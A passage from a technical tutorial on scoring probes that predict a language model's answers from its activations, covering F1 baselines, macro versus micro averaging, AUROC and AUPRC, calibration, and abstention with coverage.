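Either measure is easy to raise on its own. Predicting no for every question gives a recall of 1 for "no", and predicting it only for the one or two clearest cases will probably give a precision of 1. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) makes this objection to both measures, since moving the probability cutoff for a prediction is enough to shift them. Many papers therefore combine the two into the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

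$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{both give } c}{\text{probe predicts } c + \text{model gives } c}.$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low whenever either one is low. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.505 but an F1 of 0.02.

For "yes", the probe's F1 is $1560/1700 = 0.918$, slightly above the 0.889 from always predicting yes, which has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1. For "no", the probe's F1 is only $160/300 = 0.533$, but it beats the baseline by more, since always predicting no would score 0.333.

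These baselines follow from a short calculation. Suppose the model gives the positive answer on a share $p$ of the questions, and someone predicts it at random with probability $q$. Precision is then $p$ on average, whatever $q$ is, and recall is $q$. The resulting F1 is about

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q},$$

which rises with $q$ and reaches its maximum of $2p/(1+p)$ when $q = 1$. The best strategy without any information is therefore to predict the positive answer every time. van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, derive this baseline and open their paper by asking what an F1 of 0.8 means. If two thirds of the outputs are positive, it means nothing, because always predicting the positive answer also scores 0.8.

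In a dataset of heart patients, 46% had heart disease, so predicting heart disease for every patient gives an F1 baseline of 0.629 for the whole dataset. Of five standard classifiers, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method scored below this baseline. The test set had only about 30 patients, so chance may explain part of this, but the result shows that trained classifiers can score lower than a constant prediction.

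A weaker baseline guesses the positive answer at random, as often as it occurs, so $q = p$. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies moral values in text, uses this baseline and shows that its precision, recall and F1 all equal $p$. For one label that applies to 19% of the examples, the baseline F1 is therefore 0.19. Always predicting that label would score 0.32, so a classifier could beat the published baseline by 0.13 without having learned anything.

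**The choice of positive answer can reverse a ranking.** Here are the invented probes from the comparison of corrected scores again, with A as the original:

| Probe | Fidelity | Precision for no | Recall for no | F1 for no | F1 for yes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.533 | 0.918 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.913 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.741 | 0.904 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.615 | 0.865 |
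| Always yes | 0.80 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.889 |

Probe A has the highest F1 for "yes", and probe D scores lower than always predicting "yes". Probe C has the highest F1 for "no", and A has the lowest of the four probes. Always predicting "yes" gives an F1 of zero for "no".

The reason is that F1 for "yes" ignores one cell of the table, the 80 questions where both the probe and the model answered no. Deleting those questions would leave F1 for "yes" at 0.918, even though the probe would no longer have any correct "no" predictions. Always predicting yes would score higher on the remaining 920 questions, at 0.930. Treating the common answer as positive therefore gives a high score to a probe that has learned little more than which answer is common. Papers should report F1 for the rarer answer, or for both, and always state which answer counts as positive.

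In a yes/no task, precision for the rarer answer also determines whether a probe beats the majority baseline. When "no" is rarer, the baseline is to always predict "yes". Compared with that baseline, the probe gets one more question right each time it correctly predicts "no" and one fewer each time it wrongly predicts "no". It therefore beats the baseline if and only if its precision for "no" is above 0.50. Probe D's precision is exactly 0.50, which is why its gain over the baseline was zero.

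Tuning a probe for F1 can lower its fidelity. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. A probe whose best F1 for "no" is 0.60 should then predict "no" whenever it gives "no" a probability of at least 0.30. When that probability is below 0.50, the model is more likely to say "yes", so a cutoff of 0.50 would match more outputs.

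Nor is there a strong reason to give precision and recall equal weight. The more general score

$$F_\beta = \frac{1+\beta^2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{\beta^2}{\text{recall}}}$$

gives recall more weight when $\beta$ is above 1 and precision more weight when it is below 1. For "no", probe C beats probe A by 0.88 to 0.44 with $\beta = 2$, but A wins by 0.67 to 0.64 with $\beta = 0.5$. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) argues that F1 is rarely the best compromise for ranking classifiers. Printing precision and recall separately avoids having to choose a compromise for the reader.

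### Precision falls when the answer is rare

Recall for "no" depends only on the questions the model answered no to. Precision also depends on how many other questions there are, because each of them is a chance for a false alarm. Write $r$ for the recall, $f$ for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of the model's other answers where the probe still predicted no, and $\pi$ for the share of outputs that are no. Then

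$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The original probe has $r = 0.40$ and $f = 20/800 = 0.025$. If these rates stay the same while the model says no more or less often, the results are:

| Share of outputs that are no | Precision for no | F1 for no | F1 of always predicting no |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
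| 2% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

When 2% of the model's answers are "no", a set of 1,000 questions contains 20 "no" answers, of which the probe catches 8. It also raises 24 or 25 false alarms on the other 980, so about three out of four of its "no" predictions are wrong. Restoring precision to 0.80 at the same recall would require reducing the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to about 0.2%.

A probe for a rare behaviour can therefore have a precision of 0.94 on a balanced test set but only 0.25 in use.

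F1 is also hard to compare across datasets, because it depends on how common each answer is. The probe's F1 for "no" falls from 0.56 to 0.30 as no answers become rarer, but the F1 of the baseline, which always predicts no, falls much faster. When 50% of the answers are no, the probe scores below this baseline, even though it predicts no 16 times as often when the model answers no as when it answers yes. So a probe can have information about the model's answers and still have an F1 below the baseline, because always predicting no gives perfect recall.

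One remedy is to calculate the scores for a fixed share of positive answers. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how to adjust precision and F-scores from one ratio to another. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* gives a version of F1 that doesn't depend on the ratio,

$$\frac{2r}{r+f+1},$$

which equals the ordinary F1 when half the outputs are positive. By this measure, the original probe's F1 for "yes" drops from 0.918 to 0.757, and a constant prediction scores 0.667. Adjusted scores are useful for comparing probes across datasets, but someone who wants to use a probe needs its precision at the share they will actually meet.

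Opitz recommends reporting the recall for every answer if there are only a few, because recalls can be used to predict precision elsewhere:

$$\text{precision} \approx \text{recall} \cdot \frac{\text{share of the model's outputs that are } c}{\text{share of the probe's predictions that are } c}.$$

Running the probe on new prompts gives the denominator without having the model answer any of them. In a yes/no task, one can also estimate the numerator from the probe. If it predicts no on 3.25% of new prompts and its rates haven't changed, the model should say no on

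$$\frac{0.0325 - 0.025}{0.40 - 0.025} = 2\%$$

of them, and precision should be $0.40 \cdot 0.02/0.0325 = 0.25$. This estimate is fragile for rare answers. If the false-alarm rate on the new prompts were 3% instead of 2.5%, the model would be saying no on only about 0.7% of them. Opitz also calls the projection idealised, because new data may differ in ways that change the recalls themselves.

### More than two answers

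With several possible answers, each has its own precision and recall. Suppose a model can respond to a request in four ways: answer it, call a tool, ask the user a question or refuse. An invented probe makes these predictions on 1,000 requests:

| | Predicts answer | Predicts tool call | Predicts question | Predicts refusal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Model answers** | 360 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 400 |
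| **Model calls a tool** | 60 | 220 | 20 | 0 | 300 |
| **Model asks a question** | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| **Model refuses** | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| **Total** | 530 | 320 | 150 | 0 | 1,000 |

The probe matches 680 responses, so its fidelity is 0.68. It never predicts a refusal.

| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer | 0.679 | 0.900 | 0.774 |
| Tool call | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
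| Question | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Refusal | undefined | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Two common averages turn such a table into one number. A **micro average** adds up the counts for all responses before dividing. The probe has 680 matches out of 1,000 predictions, so its micro precision is 0.68. There are also 1,000 actual responses, so micro recall and micro F1 are 0.68 too. Whenever each case has exactly one output and one prediction, each mistake is a false alarm for one response and a miss for another. All three micro scores therefore equal accuracy, and reporting micro F1 alongside accuracy adds no information.

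Micro precision and micro recall are no longer equal if the researcher leaves a response out of the sums. For example, if they treat "answer" as the default and add up only the other three responses, the totals are 320 matches, 470 predictions and 600 actual responses. Micro precision is then 320/470, or 0.68, and micro recall is 320/600, or 0.53. The two also differ if the probe abstains on some outputs, because it then makes fewer predictions than there are outputs.

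A **macro average** is the mean of a measure's values for each response, so refusals count as much as answers do. Macro recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy, is 0.533 here, compared with 0.25 for any kind of blind guessing. Opitz shows that 0.25 is also the highest expected macro F1 for blind guessing, but reaching it requires predicting each response as often as the model gives it. Always predicting "answer", the most common response, has a macro F1 of just 0.14, so it is the wrong baseline for this measure.

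Some papers average the F1 scores, weighting each by how often its answer occurs. This weighted F1 is 0.637 in the example and again barely reflects the missed refusals. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy, and it can rise when a classifier makes more errors.

### Two scores called macro F1

Researchers use the name "macro F1" for two different formulas, as Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. One averages the F1 scores of the individual answers. The other averages precision and recall over the answers, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro F1 the second way.

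For the original yes/no probe, averaging the F1 scores for the two answers gives 0.725, while computing F1 from the mean precision and mean recall gives 0.753. Opitz and Burst prove that the second method never gives a lower score than the first. The two scores are equal only if precision equals recall for every answer, and they can differ by almost 0.5.

Their most extreme example has 100 cases of one class and 10,100 of another. The classifier gets all 100 right but assigns 10,000 cases of the larger class to the smaller one, so it is right in 200 of 10,200 cases. The smaller class has a precision of 0.01 and a recall of 1, and the larger class has the reverse, so each has an F1 of 0.02. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.02, while calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall gives 0.505.

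Such tables are rare, but the choice of formula can also change which classifier scores higher. In a smaller example, making a classifier favour one class raised its score from 0.50 to 0.55 under one formula and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.48 under the other. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the individual F1 scores. This is sensible for probes too, because combining the averages rewards a probe for overpredicting one answer and underpredicting another, a common fault when one answer is much more frequent than the others.

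Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz looked at 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure. One competing team later wrote that it had trained and validated its model without realising that the organisers calculated macro F1 differently.

If the probe never predicts a particular answer, the precision for that answer is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Opitz and Burst set it to zero. In the four-response example, setting the precision for refusals to zero gives a macro precision of 0.508, while leaving refusals out of the average gives 0.678. Leaving refusals out of the average for precision but not for recall, and then combining the two averages, gives a macro F1 of 0.597 instead of 0.521.

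F1 doesn't have this problem if one calculates it from the counts. For refusals it is $0/(0+100) = 0$, and the average of the four F1 scores is 0.514. Leaving refusals out raises the average to 0.685, which would give the probe a higher score for never predicting a refusal. If the model never gave a particular response in the test set, however, recall for that response is undefined, and the test set has no information about how well the probe would recognise it. One should therefore leave that response out of the average and say so.

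Scores for each answer also don't replace fidelity on the error subset. Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of four-option questions right, and the options are in random order. A probe that always predicts the correct option will have a precision and recall of about 0.90 for each of the letters A to D. These scores don't show that the probe is wrong about the model's answer on every question the model gets wrong. The breakdown is more informative when the labels are behaviours, such as refusing, than when they are arbitrary letters.

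A stricter check compares runs in which the model gave different answers to the same question. Kirin did this with the probe that mostly picked the correct option when the model was wrong. In 214 pairs of reasoning texts with the same question but different final options, the probe followed each text's own option 54% of the time (interval 47% to 61%), which is no better than chance. The probe seems to have learned which option suits the question, but little about which one the model would choose in that run.

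### Fidelity for each class in research on explanations

Researchers who explain classifiers with simpler models face the same problem and usually report only one overall figure. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023), for instance, defines the fidelity of a small decision tree as its accuracy against the original model's predictions. A review by Dembinsky and colleagues lists F1 as another standard choice and describes two ways of scoring fidelity in more detail.

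Moradi and Samwald (2020) compute a separate score for each class in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*. They explain a classifier with combinations of features that are strongly associated with one of its classes, such as the words "solid" and "liquid" for questions about substances. Their score for a class $C_q$ is the number of cases that both the classifier and the explanation put in $C_q$, divided by $M_q$, the number of cases the classifier put there. This is recall measured against the classifier's outputs. It should be reported with precision, because an explanation that put every case in $C_q$ would get a perfect score for that class.

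The other way applies to single rules, such as "if the message contains this word, the classifier will call it spam". Some papers in the review score a rule by its precision, which makes sense because one rule isn't supposed to cover every case. "Fidelity for class $C_q$" can therefore mean recall in one paper and precision in another, and a report on the original yes/no probe could truthfully give its fidelity for "no" as either 0.40 or 0.80.

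A paper can define a score for each class without reporting it. Moradi and Samwald's main results give one fidelity figure per dataset. Their class-by-class explanations scored 0.887 on a collection of questions sorted into 50 types, but a score like that is possible even if the explanations are almost always wrong on several rare types. A full table of 50 classes would be unwieldy, but a paper could give the lowest few recalls in a sentence. Opitz suggests reporting how much the scores vary between classes.

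### When precision matters and when recall does

Precision is more important than recall if a probe's prediction replaces the model's answer. Ashok and May made this substitution to save computing time. A wrong prediction gives the user a different answer from the one the model would have given, while a missed opportunity to stop early only uses some extra tokens. Precision should be high for every answer the probe is allowed to substitute, since the average across answers can be good even when the substitutions for one answer are often wrong.

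Recall is usually more important when a probe has to catch a behaviour before it happens, such as a risky tool call, because a missed case goes ahead unchecked, while a false alarm takes a few seconds to review. But precision determines how much reviewing there is. If the original probe were run on 10,000 requests and the behaviour occurred in 2% of them, the probe would flag about 325 requests, 245 of them wrongly, and miss 120 of the 200 real cases. Those false alarms would do much more harm if the system blocked flagged requests instead of sending them to a reviewer.

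When the harm from each kind of mistake can be roughly estimated, comparing total harm is better than comparing F1 scores. On the 1,000 questions, probe A misses 120 "no" answers and raises 20 false alarms, while D misses 40 and raises 160. D has lower fidelity than A, but it does less total harm once a missed "no" is more than 1.75 times as harmful as a false alarm. C misses none and raises 140 false alarms, so it is better than D however the two kinds of mistake are weighted.

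To estimate only how often the model gives an answer, precision and recall need to be equal but not high. The number of times the probe predicts an answer, divided by the number of times the model gives it, equals recall divided by precision. For "no" this is $0.40/0.80 = 0.5$, so the original probe predicts "no" half as often as the model answers it. Probe B, with 0.65 for both, predicts the correct number of no answers but misses 70 of the 200 that the model gives.

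## Scores without a fixed threshold and probes that may abstain

Most probes output a number for each question, such as the probability from logistic regression, and a threshold turns that number into a prediction. The threshold doesn't have to be the usual 0.5, but precision and recall can't be calculated without one.

Here are ten invented questions, sorted by the probability a probe gives to "no", with the model's actual answers:

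| Probability of no | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The same ten scores give very different results for "no" at different thresholds:

| Threshold for predicting no | Predictions of no | Correct ones | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
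| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold can only add predictions of "no", so recall never falls. Precision usually falls, but not always. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65, for example, would raise precision from 0.67 to 0.75.

### Choosing the threshold

The probe's fidelity on these questions is 0.80 with a threshold of 0.65 and 0.70 with the usual 0.50. A researcher who tries several thresholds on the test questions and reports the best result would report 0.80, but some of the 0.10 gain is probably luck. Picking the best of many layers creates the same problem, and the solution in both cases is to make the choice on validation data and keep it fixed for the test.

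Methods being compared should also get their thresholds by the same rule. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, compared probes with other ways of telling true answers from false ones. The probes used a threshold of 0.5, while the other methods used the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. Tuning a threshold helps a method, so this favoured the other methods. The probes still did better, with an accuracy of at least 0.80 on the three natural-language datasets, while the methods that compare repeated samples stayed at or below 0.56. The comparison would have been much harder to interpret if Aiersilan had tuned only the probes' thresholds.

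The same experiment shows how arbitrary a score at one threshold can be. One competing method checked whether repeated samples matched word for word. Its AUROC was between 0.467 and 0.505, about what chance would give, but its F1 ranged from 0.010 to 0.678. The method gave most cases identical scores, so a tiny change in the threshold could switch nearly all of its predictions. When the data are evenly split, always predicting the positive answer gives an F1 of about 0.67, and almost never predicting it gives an F1 near zero.

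### AUROC counts pairs

AUROC avoids the choice of threshold by using only the order of the scores. Take one question the model answered "no" to and one it answered "yes" to, and check whether the probe gave the first a higher probability of "no". AUROC is the share of such pairs for which it did, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -}\Bigl[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_j\}\Bigr].$$

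Here $s$ is the probe's score, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. The ten questions contain four "no" answers and six "yes" answers, which makes 24 pairs. The first two "no" answers each outrank all six "yes" answers, the third outranks five and the last outranks three. AUROC is therefore 20/24, or 0.83.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the share of pairs, each made of one positive and one negative example, in which the positive example gets the higher score. Random scores order about half the pairs correctly, so the baseline is 0.5 however rare the positive answer is.

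An AUROC above 0.5 shows only that a probe does better than guessing. If the model is right on 90% of the questions it answers "yes" to and 90% of those it answers "no" to, an answer key used as a probe has an AUROC of 0.90. The questions the model gets wrong therefore matter as much for AUROC as they do for accuracy.

**AUROC can be high while precision is low.** Suppose there are ten times as many "yes" answers with the same spread of scores, making 60 "yes" answers and still four "no" answers. AUROC stays at 0.83 because each "no" answer still outranks the same share of "yes" answers. But at a threshold of 0.65, the probe produces ten false alarms instead of one, so its precision drops from 0.75 to 3/13, or about 0.23.

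Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) demonstrated this with simulated classifiers in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. One classifier found 500 of 1,000 positive cases and raised 160 false alarms among 1,000 negative cases, for a precision of about 75%. With 10,000 negative cases, the same point on its ROC curve meant 1,600 false alarms and a precision of about 25%, although its AUROC was still 0.8.

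They also tested five programs that search a worm's genome for a certain kind of gene, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but the area under its precision-recall curve was only 0.054.

### Precision-recall curves and the dispute over rare answers

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. People often summarise it by the area under it, AUPRC, or by a close relative called average precision, which takes the precision at each positive case's score and averages over the positive cases. For the ten questions, this is

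$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{3}{4} + \frac{4}{7}\right) = 0.83.$$

With ten times as many "yes" answers, average precision falls to 0.59. The baseline also falls, from 0.40 for the ten questions to 0.06 for the larger set. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, explains that a random classifier's average precision equals the prevalence, the share of positive cases. RNAmicro's score of 0.054 is low, but it is almost seven times its baseline of 0.008. Readers therefore need the prevalence to interpret the AUPRC a paper reports.

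Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that precision-recall plots are better for imbalanced data. They argue mainly that people misread ROC plots. A false-alarm rate of 16% can look harmless even when there are enough negative cases to produce many false alarms, whereas a precision of 25% directly gives the share of alarms that will be correct. They also show that AUROC can miss differences among the top-scoring cases. Two of their simulated classifiers both had an AUROC of 0.8, though one clearly ranked more positive cases at the top.

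McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the popular version of this advice, that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing classifiers when positives are rare, is wrong. They start by writing both areas in the same form. Set the threshold $t$ at the score of each positive case in turn. Let $f(t)$ be the false-alarm rate at that threshold, $g(t)$ the share of all cases that score above it, and $\pi$ the prevalence. Averaging over the positive cases gives

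$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(t)\bigr], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{g(t)}\right].$$

For a fixed dataset, the only real difference is the division by $g(t)$. Few cases score above a high threshold, so $g(t)$ is small there and false alarms among the highest-scoring cases count for more.

Among the ten questions, the probe twice ranks a "yes" answer directly above a "no" answer, in third and fourth place and in sixth and seventh. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.875. Swapping the higher pair raises average precision to 0.89, while swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.85. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any such neighbouring pair improves AUROC by the same amount but improves AUPRC more when the pair's scores are higher. This doesn't depend on how rare the positive answer is, so they think the choice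 between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter.

They recommend AUROC for comparing classifiers before anyone knows how people will use them, and also when missed cases are very costly, since missed cases have low scores. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are expensive and people will follow up only the top cases, as in choosing molecules for drug trials. Searching for genes to confirm in a laboratory seems to be a similar case, and there the two measures rank the programs differently. MiRFinder, another of the five programs, had a lower AUROC (0.772) than RNAmicro, but its AUPRC (0.106) was twice as high.

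Their other objection is that when the positive answer is much rarer in one group than in another, the corrections that raise AUPRC most tend to lie in the group where it is more common. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, repeatedly selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and, under the more realistic of two procedures, worsened it in the 1% group. The effect was weaker on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. For probes, the groups could be datasets, and choosing a layer by its AUPRC on pooled questions may select one that works mainly on the datasets where the model often gives the positive answer.

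A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that make the claim McDermott and colleagues dispute, 167 of them without a citation. The two sides disagree less than these counts suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier are mostly concerned with how a finished classifier will perform in use, and their warning about precision still holds. McDermott and colleagues mostly discuss choosing between classifiers, where it doesn't matter whether a score looks high, and they encourage people to report both measures.

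For a probe that flags a rare behaviour, recall at a false-alarm rate the reviewers can handle, together with the precision expected at the real prevalence, is more useful than AUROC or AUPRC. AUROC includes false-alarm rates of 50% and more, where reviewers would have too many false alarms to check, and AUPRC depends on the prevalence in the test set.

### Calibration to the model's output

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all of a probe's probabilities doesn't change it. But the probabilities themselves matter if people use them to decide when to trust the probe. A probe is calibrated to the model's output if the model gives the probe's predicted answer on 80% of the questions where the probe assigns that answer a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability.

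The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the $N$ predictions into bins by their probability and compares the average probability in each bin $b$ with the share of predictions that matched the output:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{agreement}(b) - \text{average probability}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in the bin. Small bins inflate it. With ten questions in a bin and a true agreement rate of 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated probe will be off by about 0.10 on average.

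Sarfati and colleagues use this formula with a different label, whether the forecast turned out to be correct. This measures calibration to the truth rather than to the model's output, and a probe can have either without the other. Suppose a probe gives its predicted answer a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 questions. The model gives that answer on 95 of them, but the answer is correct on only 60. The probe is perfectly calibrated to the model's output, but anyone who read 0.95 as the chance that the answer is correct would be overconfident by 35 percentage points. A model that keeps repeating the same misconception is easy to predict, so a good probe should give high probabilities to many wrong answers.

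Good calibration doesn't imply good discrimination either, as Sarfati and colleagues note. If a model answers yes to 800 of 1,000 questions, a probe that always gives yes a probability of 0.80 has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0, and lower is better. The constant probe scores

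$$0.8 \cdot (1 - 0.8)^2 + 0.2 \cdot (0 - 0.8)^2 = 0.16,$$

which is the baseline a real probe has to beat.

Balancing the training data usually leaves a probe miscalibrated for ordinary use. Suppose a probe is calibrated on a set where half the model's outputs are "no", then used on questions where only 2% of them are "no". If the distribution of activations for each answer is unchanged, a predicted probability of 0.95 for "no" corresponds to a true probability of about 0.28. One can correct for this if the new share of "no" outputs is known, or recalibrate the probe on a sample of ordinary questions.

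### Predicting only when confident

A probe with useful probabilities can abstain when its highest probability is low. Ashok and May built their experiments around this idea, using eight multiple-choice datasets and reducing each question to the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a short explanation and then its answer. A linear probe used the layer 18 activations at the last token of the input, before the explanation began, to predict which option the model would choose.

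On a validation set, they looked for the lowest threshold $q$ at which the confident predictions matched the model's output at least 90% of the time:

$$\frac{\#\{i : p_i \ge q \text{ and } \hat{y}_i = y_i\}}{\#\{i : p_i \ge q\}} \ge 0.9.$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the option to which the probe assigns the highest probability, $p_i$ is that probability, and $y_i$ is the model's output. For a new question, the system returns the probe's prediction if its probability reaches $q$. Otherwise the model writes its explanation and answers as usual. If no threshold meets the condition, the probe always abstains.

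Coverage, the share of questions on which the probe made a prediction, averaged 37% across the multiple-choice datasets. It was higher when the model was more predictable. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the probe matched 88% of the model's outputs even without abstaining, so it could cover a large part of the test set. On medical exam questions and two other datasets, it matched far fewer outputs and abstained more.

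Ashok and May then extended the method to sentiment, topic, toxicity and fact-checking tasks, for a total of 27 datasets. The method reduced the number of model runs by 65% on average and by at least 4.7% on every dataset. Accuracy against the true answers rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and fell by at most 1.34 points on any dataset.

The small accuracy loss doesn't show that users got the answers the model would have given. Suppose the probe covers 650 of 1,000 two-option questions and matches the model's output on 90% of them. Users then get a different answer on 65 questions. With two options, a prediction that differs from a wrong answer must be right, so if the model would have been right on 33 of those questions and wrong on the other 32, accuracy falls by only one question in a thousand. Something like this probably happened, because Ashok and May found that the probe tended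 to miss the model's answer on questions the model was more likely to get wrong. This helps someone who wants correct answers with less compute, but all 65 changed answers still count against the probe's fidelity to the model.

The method worked less well for other behaviours. When the model had to write its answer in JSON, a structured format, the probe for format errors covered a bit over 8% of cases on two datasets and abstained on every case in a third. Probes for whether the model would express low confidence typically covered about 4% of cases. Probes for whether the multiple-choice answer would be wrong were near random, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later predicted correctness on trivia questions more successfully. Larger Llama models were easier to predict, and longer outputs were somewhat harder. In the NeurIPS conference version of the paper, Ashok and May add that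 a warning system built on the probes cut successful jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests, by 91%. How valuable this is depends on how many harmless requests the system also stopped.

### Why agreement needs coverage next to it

Write $c$ for coverage and $s$ for the agreement on covered cases. Of the predictions the probe makes, a share $s$ is right, which is precision averaged over all the answers. Of all the model's outputs, the probe correctly predicts a share

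$$c \cdot s \le c,$$

which is the corresponding recall. At 37% coverage and 90% agreement, it is 0.33. No improvement in agreement can raise it above 0.37 unless the probe also abstains less.

Like precision and recall, agreement and coverage are each easy to improve alone. When Ashok and May raised the required level of agreement, nothing changed at first, and then agreement rose while coverage fell towards zero. A curve of agreement against coverage shows this trade-off, and one can compare two probes by their agreement at the same coverage.

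The majority baseline also has to come from the covered cases. Suppose a model answers yes to 800 of 1,000 questions, and a probe covers 400 of them, predicts yes every time and is right 372 times. Its agreement is 93%, compared with an overall baseline of 80%, but always predicting yes would also score 93% on those 400 questions. The probe selects questions on which the model nearly always says yes, which may be useful, but its recall for "no" is zero. Reporting coverage separately for each answer the model gave would show that the probe covers 46.5% of the yes answers and only 14% of the no answers.

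### What the statistical guarantee assumes

Ashok and May describe their thresholds as a form of conformal prediction and say that this provably limits the probe's error rate. Standard conformal prediction computes, for each validation question, one minus the probability the probe gave to the model's actual output. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest of these values. For a new question, the method lists every answer whose value is no higher than the cutoff. The value for the model's actual output is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the list contains that output at least 90% of the time.

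This argument holds only if the validation and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their statistical properties. Questions drawn at random from the same source are exchangeable. New kinds of prompts, an updated model or a different sampling temperature can violate this condition.

The standard theorem also doesn't guarantee what Ashok and May need, which is 90% agreement among the questions the probe answers. Its 90% applies to all questions, and an empty list counts as a miss, so the list can be empty at most about 10% of the time. Their probe abstained on 63% of the multiple-choice questions. They check agreement among the answered questions on the validation set, which gives a sensible estimate but no proven bound. If only 50 validation questions pass the threshold and 45 match, the 95% interval for the true agreement runs from 0.79 to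 0.96. Picking the lowest threshold that meets the target also favours thresholds that did well by chance. On the JSON task, agreement fell as low as 84%, below the target.

A safer rule would require the lower end of a confidence interval to reach 0.90, with a correction for the number of thresholds tried. Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the average over all answers, so agreement could still be poor for a rare answer.

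Ashok and May tested probes without exchangeability on the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks by training and calibrating them on every dataset except the one used for testing. On average, the saving was 81% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The higher saving may not be an improvement, because a probe that is too confident on unfamiliar questions abstains less, which saves more tokens but produces more wrong predictions. They also saw overconfidence in their weak probes on the first tokens of a question, which were slightly more confident than the probes on the last tokens. Before using a probe on a new kind of question, it is therefore worth letting the model answer a few hundred of them in full and using the results to set the threshold again.

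## What can be predicted without reading the model's activations

The majority baseline ignores the question, so a probe can beat it just by recognising what kind of question it has been given. Suppose a model refuses most questions about recent events and answers most others. A probe that picks up the year in the question will predict refusals well, but so could anyone who read the question. To find out whether the activations help, one has to compare the probe with predictors that don't use them:

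| Baseline | What it uses | What a probe has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | word counts and simple features of the text | prediction from topic, keywords or length |
| Embedding model | a vector summarising the text's meaning | prediction from meaning, as a general-purpose reader would represent it |
| Another model's activations | the same question, processed by a different language model | prediction from anything similar models pick up, such as difficulty |
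| The model's own output probabilities | the probabilities it gives to the possible answers | prediction from what the model outputs anyway |

All of these should be trained and tested on the same questions as the probe, with the same labels.

### Predicting from the text

The usual text-only classifier is logistic regression on word counts. Most researchers adjust the counts with TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others.

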